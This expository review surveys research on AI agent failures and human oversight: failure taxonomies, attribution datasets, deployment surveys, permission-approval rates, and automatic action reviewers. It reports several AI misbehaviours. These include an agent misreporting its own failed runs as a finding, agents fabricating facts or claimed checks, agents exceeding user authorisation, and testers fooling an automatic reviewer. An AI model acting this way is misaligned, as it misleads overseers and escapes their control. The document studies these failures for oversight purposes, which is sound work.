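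Epoch AI also tested models on its own work, including research planning, data analysis and graphic design, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The criteria a model meets may be the easier ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done.

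In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A bank's research module would make a similar mistake if its credit-bureau query failed and it reported that the bakery had no credit history, an error that only the trace would reveal.

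Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capability index. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

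The test covers a small set of tasks at one organisation, and the range of tasks models can handle is growing. Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The models in the November test also preferred their own output to better work by people. If they do the same with credit memos, that is another reason not to use one model as both analyst and critic.

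## Studies of failed runs

Repeated tests measure how often an agent fails but rarely show why. To find out, researchers read the traces of failed runs from beginning to end and label what went wrong. A bank could do the same with the traces behind credit memos that its loan officers rejected. Two people may read the same trace differently, so careful researchers have several people label each trace independently and report how closely the labels agree.

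The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases in which two readers agree and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. If each reader sees a certain fault in half the traces, chance alone makes them agree half the time. Agreement in 94% of cases then gives a kappa of 0.88. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

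### Fourteen ways to fail

Much of this research starts from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). The researchers collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, some of which, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company with agents as programmers and testers. With the help of expert annotators, they analysed 150 traces closely and sorted the faults into 14 failure modes in three groups.

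| Group | Failure modes | Example from the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop | The analyst and the critic exchange the same draft again and again because nothing tells them when to finish |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | The researcher reports that the bakery's owner has debts from a second business, and the analyst leaves them out of the ratio |
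| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly | The critic opens the tax return, sees the insurance payout listed as income, and approves the draft anyway |

People who applied these definitions agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88, but this was measured on only 15 traces. The researchers used an LLM to label the full collection, and its labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.77.

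A MAST label describes how a failure looked but may not reveal its cause. Wang and colleagues labelled 44 failed runs "incorrect verification" and traced them to five kinds of cause. In 16 runs an agent had made a wrong decision, and in another 16 it had invented a fact. The rest began with a garbled handoff, a misread observation or a defective task description. If the bank's critic approves a bad memo, the remedy could therefore be to require a page reference for every figure or to check that the critic received the right application, depending on the cause.

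The group names can also mislead. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) reread traces labelled as inter-agent misalignment to find cases where one agent misjudged what another knew or needed. They excluded 258 traces from mathematics tasks because the agent's "partner" was only a program that ran code. Of 242 other traces, 39 were clear cases. In one, an agent asked for the password to a music account when the music service needed an access token.

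Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix two of the frameworks. ChatDev originally completed 25.0% of a set of programming tasks. It completed 34.4% after they rewrote the agents' role instructions, and 40.6% after they changed how the agents worked together and checked the result. In AG2, better instructions raised the score on mathematics problems by about five percentage points. These gains are useful, but the improved ChatDev still failed on most of the tasks.

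The models in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which include GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, are now several generations old. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the MAST labels to newer systems, in which agents could consult a stronger model, and found that ignored input and incorrect verification were the most common errors. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that work for different owners and hold private information, as would happen if the bakery's accountant answered the bank through an agent. Some MAST modes, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not arise in these systems, but they also fail in new ways that need their own categories.

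### Which agent, and which step?

A builder who wants to repair a system needs to know which module to change. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive error. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Some of its runs exceed 100 steps.

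A decisive error is one whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. Agent i's action at step t is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. When a run contains several, the label goes to the earliest. If the bank's critic had missed the insurance payout, the error would be attributed to the document reader under this rule, although a better critic would also have prevented the faulty memo and might be cheaper to build.

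Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, nearly half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements and settled these by discussion. In a similar project, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts' independent labels scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa. Automatic methods therefore have to match labels that people don't fully agree on.

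The best methods of 2025 identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases on average, and the decisive step in 14.2%. Models were better at finding the agent when they read the whole log at once, but usually better at finding the step when they checked each step in turn. On the longest Magentic-One runs, no method found more than a few of the decisive steps.

Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) have since done much better in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. One agent turns the trace into a graph that records what each part of the run received and produced, and links a later part to an earlier one if the later part reused something faulty from it. A second agent starts near the failure and follows the links backwards, checking the original log before it blames an earlier step. An auditor would trace the bakery's ratio of 1.40 in much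 the same way, from the memo back to the analyst's division, then to the reader's $84,000, then to the tax return.

| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log (2026) | 67% | 46% | 50% | 22% |
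| Claude Opus 5, graph (2026) | 71% | 55% | 64% | 29% |

In all these tests the model did not have the correct answer to the original question, and neither would the bank. The graph method placed the error within three steps of the labeled step in 84% of the generated teams' runs, though three steps is a wide margin in a run of ten. On Magentic-One, which is closer to a system a company might use, the method missed the exact step about 70% of the time.

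### Scores that need no understanding

A method can score well on some tests without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of customer-service runs. Most of those agents had given up, and by convention the label then goes to the point where they stopped. On Who&When, always naming the best fixed position is right only 16% of the time for generated teams and 12% for Magentic-One. The newest methods score well above these baselines, but GPT-4o scored below the baseline on Magentic-One, at 9%.

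Naagarajan and Streif also replayed 596 failed runs to look for a step after which success was no longer possible. They found such a step in only 66 runs (11.1%). The share depended heavily on the task. With the same model, it was about 2% in retail and 36% in airline bookings. When an agent leaves something undone, there may be no good way to say which step caused the failure. For example, if no module ever addressed how the bakery's owner would run two shops at once, each module had many chances to do so, and none was decisive.

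Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by causing the failures themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. This makes the responsible step certain, but an inserted error can leave traces that a natural one would not. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting program to find the errors from each step's reasoning alone. It found 95% to 100% of them in the two systems that record reasoning. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8% in one of those systems.

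In that system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Small models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its test on Who&When Pro because scores on them were already nearly perfect. Such clues may partly explain those scores.

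On another dataset, which has both inserted and natural errors, a similar word-counting program found 66% of the inserted errors but 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. A bank choosing a tool to diagnose its own failed runs should therefore ask for results on natural failures.

### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues traced each error from its origin to the final failure in 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and 7 from the MAST collection. They had an LLM, Claude, label the runs, with a fresh instance for each trace and a written protocol of about four pages. Most of their questions had no human labels, so they could compare only the location of the error. In 59% of the Who&When runs, Claude's answer was within one step of the human label. Claude placed the error earlier than the human did in 37 of the 88 runs, usually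 because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the step the human had labelled only acted on it.

Errors tended to start early. In the Who&When runs, the median starting point was 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a median of a further 67% of the run. In 40 of the 95 runs, an agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information. In 25, an agent made up a fact or a search result, or claimed to have done a check that it hadn't.

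The traces of 68 runs (the 72% mentioned earlier) contained evidence against the error, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported that it had verified the gyms. In the bank example, this would be like a critic writing "includes insurance proceeds" beside the $84,000 and still approving the ratio.

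An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), and no response in the whole sample fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator detected that the run was stuck in a loop and made a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind the loop, and the loop then returned in another form.

The sample leaves out runs that recovered fully, so a bank can't use the 88% figure to estimate how often its critic would overlook such evidence. The figure could still help the bank decide where to look when a memo turns out to be wrong.

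Claude's judgements about rollback, discussed earlier, came from a wider assessment of which controls could have addressed each error. Claude judged that an independent checker that reads the evidence the worker ignored could have addressed the error in 74% of cases, fixed rules about the task in 67%, and human review in 33%. It never rated human review as the most direct control. These percentages are also an LLM's untested opinion. None of the original runs had a person in the loop, so the figure for human review is especially speculative.

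### Crashes blamed on agents

A text search of all 184 Who&When runs, which does not depend on Claude's judgement, found the content-filter crashes mentioned earlier in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these 26, the harness itself supplied the final answer. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator for 4 of those 25 failures and another agent, mostly the web surfer, for the other 21.

The web surfer may well have made a mistake earlier in some of these runs. But the label leaves out the crash, so a builder who relied on it would work on web browsing when the harness also needed repair. Counts over many runs have the same problem. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had suggested that such counts are more useful than single verdicts, because every automatic method they tried blamed the web surfer most often, as the human labelers did. But the automatic and human counts both include the runs that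 crashed.

Jarmak recommends ruling out the test and its environment before blaming an agent. One way is to run the same agent in a different harness or environment and see whether it still fails. Jarmak would also allow "unresolved" as a verdict when the evidence fits several causes, an option Who&When does not have.

### Is the design or the model at fault?

After the repairs to ChatDev and AG2, Cemri and colleagues conjectured that the design of a multi-agent system may matter more than the model inside it. Their experiments show that design matters when the model stays the same, but measuring the gain from a rewritten prompt does not show how much a stronger model would have gained with the old prompt.

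MAST's categories also bias the results towards the conjecture, because they mainly cover faults of the system and include no group for a model that simply reasons badly. *MAADBench* (2026) added categories for single-agent errors and for errors passed on from earlier steps. Reasoning errors and passed-on errors dominated with all five models it tested, although it uses its own tasks and assigns the categories by fixed rules.

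Many failures could be blamed on either the model or the harness, the software around it. When an agent invents a search result, a better model might not have done so, and a harness that rejects any claim without a source would have stopped it from spreading. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, reports both effects in travel planning. GPT-4 produced a plan that met every constraint 0.6% of the time, stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and programs that formally check the plan raised success much further. The review also found that adding software around a model does not always improve reliability.

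Bakish and colleagues' work on blame assignment includes a small direct comparison between using a newer model and improving the layout of the logs. Given the raw logs of the generated teams, Claude Opus 5 found the decisive step in 46% of runs, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 found it in about 20%. When the researchers grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, Opus 5 rose to 49%, Sonnet 4 to 48% and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 45%. The better layout helped the older models almost as much as replacing them with Opus 5 would have, but it helped Opus 5 very little. If this holds more widely, whether a particular bank would gain more from a newer model or a better design depends on which model it already has and how poorly its current design suits that model.

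### Failures that nobody collects

People can study a failed run only if they know it failed. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that failure catalogues and methods of assigning blame need a visible sign, such as a crash or an unfinished task. A memo that overstates the bakery's income and leads to an approved loan shows no such sign, at least until the bakery misses a payment. Errors also occur in runs that end well, so *MASIF* (2026) studies successful traces alongside failed ones. An error that does no harm in one loan application may determine the decision on the next.

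Collections of failures can't show how often systems fail. If 40% of the labelled faults involve checking, the share of all runs with a checking fault could be tiny or large, depending on how many runs succeeded and how many failures went unnoticed. Most of the collections also predate the current models, which may no longer produce some of the faults.

Naagarajan and Streif tried to detect silent failures as they happen. Asking an LLM whether a customer-service run had succeeded was useless, since it called 99% of the runs failures. A monitor that compared the agent's internal activity with that of known successful runs did better. When allowed false alarms on 10% of good runs, a quarter of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed. At those rates, if 50 of a bank's 1,000 memos were wrong, the monitor would raise about 127 alarms, about 32 of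 them correct, and miss the other 18 wrong memos. The researchers recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first. The monitor needs access to the model's internal activity, which a bank that rents its model from another company usually doesn't have.

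## Surveys and usage records of deployed agents

To learn about the people who work with agents every day, researchers survey builders and users about what they do, and analyze usage records to count what users approve, refuse or interrupt. Studies of failed runs reveal little about these people. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most earlier research on AI oversight was conceptual or used artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study oversight in real settings.

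We can't tell from a count of human approvals why a person is involved. The loan officer might sign the bakery's memo for any of three reasons. The system may be unable to finish alone, because only the officer can ask the owner about running two shops at once. The system may be able to decide, but the bank may not trust it to. Or a rule or a customer may require a person's signature, however good the system is. These cases look the same in a usage log, but each calls for a different response. The bank would need to give the system more information or access in the first case, collect evidence that it is reliable in the second, and get the requirement changed in the third.

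### How builders limit their agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, and reported the results in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Their main survey results cover 86 systems that were in regular use or on trial. All the questions were optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

| Finding | Share | Systems |
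|---|---|---|
| Mainly serves people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 |
| Used in finance or banking | 44% | 69 |
| Runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Runs fewer than five steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 |
| People evaluate the outputs | 74% | 31 |
| An LLM evaluates the outputs | 52% | 31 |

Limiting the number of steps also limits how far errors can compound. If each step is 97% accurate, the chance of an error-free run is 54% with twenty steps and 74% with ten.

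Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the main tasks in advance. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each task but not which tasks to do, much like the modules in the loan system.

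Respondents could name several evaluation methods, so the 74% measures how many teams use human judgement, not how much of the checking people do. Pan and colleagues nevertheless describe these systems as depending "primarily" on human evaluation. The figure includes both experts who help test an agent during development and people who approve its work in use.

Respondents most often chose core technical performance as their top challenge (38%). This category covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work. Only 17% chose compliance and 3% governance.

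### Why builders keep people involved

The interviewed teams said correctness is hard to verify outside programming. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test cases with known answers, and relied on user feedback, expert review or comparisons between versions. Some teams that wanted such a set had to spend months collecting examples and paying experts to label them.

Feedback may also arrive too late to help much. The insurance agent's team learns about some mistakes only when they cause a financial loss or delay a patient's approval. Similarly, a bank may not learn for years whether a seven-year loan will be repaid.

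Upgrading the model can break a working system. Builders fit their instructions, software and tests to how one model behaves, and a newer model may behave differently even if it is more capable. Some teams therefore keep running the old model alongside the new one. Results from before an upgrade are also a weak reason to remove the human reviewer afterward.

Developers may not know what to fix even when they have good test data. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who develop LLM products. Many could see that outputs were poor but could not tell whether the instructions, the document search or the model was at fault.

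Several teams combine automatic and human checks. An LLM scores its confidence in each output, and an expert reviews all the low-confidence cases plus a random sample of the others. The random sample may reveal errors in outputs that received high confidence scores.

The survey is better evidence of how builders think than of how common each practice is. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through their professional networks and events connected with Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Company policies determined who could talk to the researchers. The researchers also looked for successful deployments, which leaves out projects that builders abandoned because the agents needed too much supervision. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points for the figure on step limits and 15 for the figure on human evaluation.

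The researchers do not present their percentages as fixed estimates. Models have improved a great deal since November 2025, so builders may well allow agents more steps now. Late feedback will probably remain a reason for human review for longer, because a better model does not shorten the wait to learn whether a loan is repaid.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

Usage records don't rely on people's memory of what they do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and almost a million tool calls that customers' own systems made through Anthropic's public interface.

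At the time, Claude Code asked the user before each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Users also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience. A turn is one stretch of work by Claude before it stops or the user stops it, and the share of turns interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

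Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise Claude as they gain experience. New users approve each action (human in the loop), so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong (human on the loop).

Other explanations are possible. The default setting pushes new users towards approvals, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months probably also differ from those who stop after ten.

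Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic notes that the change may be slower or take another form in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it, unlike in programming. A loan officer who watches the analyst calculate a ratio of 1.40 has no obvious reason to interrupt.

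### What the tool calls can show

In the data from customers' systems, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

Human involvement was lower on complex tasks. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. The company could not test the second explanation because it could not measure how experienced these users were.

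Claude made all these classifications from the text around each call. When Anthropic checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation may contain a human's message only because an agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

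Claude also has no access to later reviews, so if the bank's officer reads the memo the next morning, the calls that produced it may still look unsupervised. Claude cannot always distinguish a real payment from a simulated one in a test. The 20-point gap between simple and complex tasks is uncertain too, because these errors may not be equally common in both groups.

The percentages are shares of tool calls, not of systems or decisions, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. An agent that edits a hundred files contributes far more calls than one that answers a single question. If a loan system made 124 reversible calls and then paid out the money, only 0.8% of its calls would be irreversible, even though every run would end in an action the bank could not undo.

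### How often people accept a permission request

Claude Code users accept almost every permission request. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and a later figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. They may give plans more thought, though a user can also reject a plan just to refine it.

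A 97% acceptance rate could come from careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a reviewing agent replaces the user and approves about 99% of the requests it sees.

The steps users take to avoid permission requests are better evidence of fatigue. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had either done this at some point or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In June, 48% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed either every shell command or every program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much.

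Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

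Respondents' caution depended on the request. About 77% checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. During the work, 69% interrupted or redirected agents, and 52% checked the result afterwards. These figures are self-reported and come from a convenience sample, and most people don't like to admit that they approve requests without reading them.

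Some approval requests give the user little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, for instance because it named a script without indicating what the script would do. Some reports had both problems. The study covers only cases with damage, so it cannot show how often an uninformative request leads to harm. Researchers have to plant errors to find out whether approvals catch them. In one such test by Anthropic, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

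### What has replaced the requests

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced automatic reviewers to take over most of these approvals. OpenAI's reviewer is a separate agent that checks only the actions Codex would take outside its sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it may work freely.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The other 720 would previously have waited for a person's approval. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. Sessions now stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often, although the ratio depends on the task and sandbox settings. The researchers warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

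Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In late October, the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. A classifier model allows or blocks actions, checking whether they are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

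An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

Some customers also require human approval for certain actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health who does not let Claude send messages to other people without approval. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so they are not a representative sample. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default.

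Older figures are harder to use now that the default has changed. Anthropic's 20% and 40% for auto-approval date from when users had to choose it. Users who now leave the settings alone get automatic review, so their use of it is weak evidence of how much they trust the agent.

Neither company's reviewer would have helped with the bakery's application, because the document reader had permission to open the tax return and recording a wrong figure in the case file breaks no security rule. Permission checks, whether by a person or a classifier, determine whether an agent may take an action, so the loan officer still has to judge whether the conclusion is right, even when tool calls are reviewed automatically.

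### Larger tasks and more agents per person

People are also giving agents larger tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed the use of Codex. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled individual users sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. These figures do not show whether Codex completed the work.

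Most users in organisations still supervised one agent at a time. In one week in June 2026, 67.4% of them never had two Codex tasks running at once. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users ran five or more at once at some point that week. Staff there have unlimited use and know the product well, so usage at other companies may not develop the same way. The study doesn't include approval rates, but someone running five agents at once can hardly read every action before it happens.

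### Which kind of dependence the data can separate

Usage logs record that a person stepped in but seldom why. Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns comes closest to giving reasons, because Claude sorted the cases in which it had stopped on its own by reason. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of these cases, to collect diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to request a password or other access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%.

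These categories overlap in practice. A missing password suggests that the system cannot finish, and a request for approval suggests a lack of trust or a rule. But if the bank withholds the password to its payment system because it does not trust the agent, the log will still record a missing password. The loan system's analyst cannot open the applicant's file for a similar reason.

Besides giving permission, people supply goals and knowledge. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, across about 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about 12 actions per message from an expert, compared with five per message from a novice.

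Sessions with novices reached verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time. With users of at least intermediate skill, the rate was 28% to 33%, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in the type and value of the work. This suggests that the agent's success depends on what its user knows. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user may seem more expert when a session goes well.

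The interviews by Pan and colleagues are the best evidence that distrust is a separate reason for limiting agents. Teams said they deliberately limited what agents could do because they valued control and reliability over capability. Systems that serve outside customers often required approval at critical steps, where a mistake could lose money or trust. But the figure of ten steps combines every reason for stopping, so it cannot show how many builders would remove the limit if the law and their customers allowed it.

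Some people want to stay involved for reasons unrelated to ability, trust or rules. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work. In 74% of 1,535 responses about particular tasks, the most the developers would accept was AI-produced work that takes effect only after a person approves it. In another 10%, they would let AI go ahead unless a person objected, and in 16% they accepted full automation.

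Developers who identified strongly with a task were less willing to let AI make the decisions, and some said they enjoyed programming. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. The survey measured developers' preferences at one company, not what they let AI do. Still, it suggests that a loan officer who likes meeting business owners might want to keep that part of the job even if the system could do it without help.

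A bank could better separate the reasons by testing the system on old applications. It would give the system the complete file, let it work without an officer, and record every point where it could not continue. If supplying a document or password lets the system continue, the cause was missing information or access. If the system reaches a recommendation but the bank still wants a signature, the bank's managers can say whether the reason is a regulation, a contract or their own doubts.

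## Experiments on people who check agents' work

Researchers cannot tell from usage logs how many approvals were mistakes, so they give people work that contains known errors and count how many errors those people find. The share found is the catch rate in the formula for when a human review is worthwhile.

### Why supervisors lose practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a task takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled and aware of what the system is doing. Operators still have to take over when the automation fails, which is when they most need that skill. A loan officer who calculates debt-service ratios from tax returns every week occasionally comes across insurance payouts and learns to look for them, but an officer who reads only finished memos doesn't get that practice.

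*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research, which found that people watch a system less closely once it has proved reliable. They also lose track of what a highly automated system is doing, so they intervene less effectively. Automation bias, or accepting a machine's suggestion too readily, affects individual decisions.

A bank needs to know which of these problems it has. An officer who has lost the skill could spend an hour with the bakery's tax return and still miss the payout, while an officer with automation bias never opens the return but would recognise the payout immediately if they did.

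### How well people and AI do together

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. If loan officers average 70 points alone and 75 with AI on a test with a standard deviation of 10, g is about 0.5.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights how much the result depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Adding a person to a stronger AI lowered performance (g = −0.54), presumably because people overruled correct answers as well as wrong ones. In one study of radiologists, AI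 predictions did not improve average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement.

The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and few used LLMs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that combinations of people and AI showed losses on decisions but gains on creating content, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. The losses may therefore have been fading.

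Newer studies suggest that they are not. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

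Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the loan system, where the officer knows the owner and the modules read the documents.

A bank can't decide from these averages alone whether to keep an officer as reviewer. It would have to know in advance whether its officers or its system made better decisions, and it learns that only over years of repayments. It might also accept slightly worse decisions on average if the officer prevented a few very large losses, an effect these analyses did not measure.

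### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people notice when a coding agent's work is wrong. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with an error that the automatic checks caught, and one with a silent defect, an error that the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

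Participants readily identified the errors that made the checks fail. They fixed far fewer of the silent ones:

| Group or situation | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|
| All participants | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| First round | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round, after seeing their earlier results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Beginners in Python | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers | 39% |
| Advanced programmers | 57% |
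| Directly after a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After a visible failure and then a correct solution | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in Python helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

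Participants relied on the automatic checks alone in only 6 of the 71 cases. In another 23, they made a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40, they tested a risk that came from the task's requirements, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, the participant saw the evidence but did not realise what it meant.

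One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A loan officer who divides the bakery's $84,000 by $60,000 again is doing a generic check, like rerunning the example, because the division was already correct.

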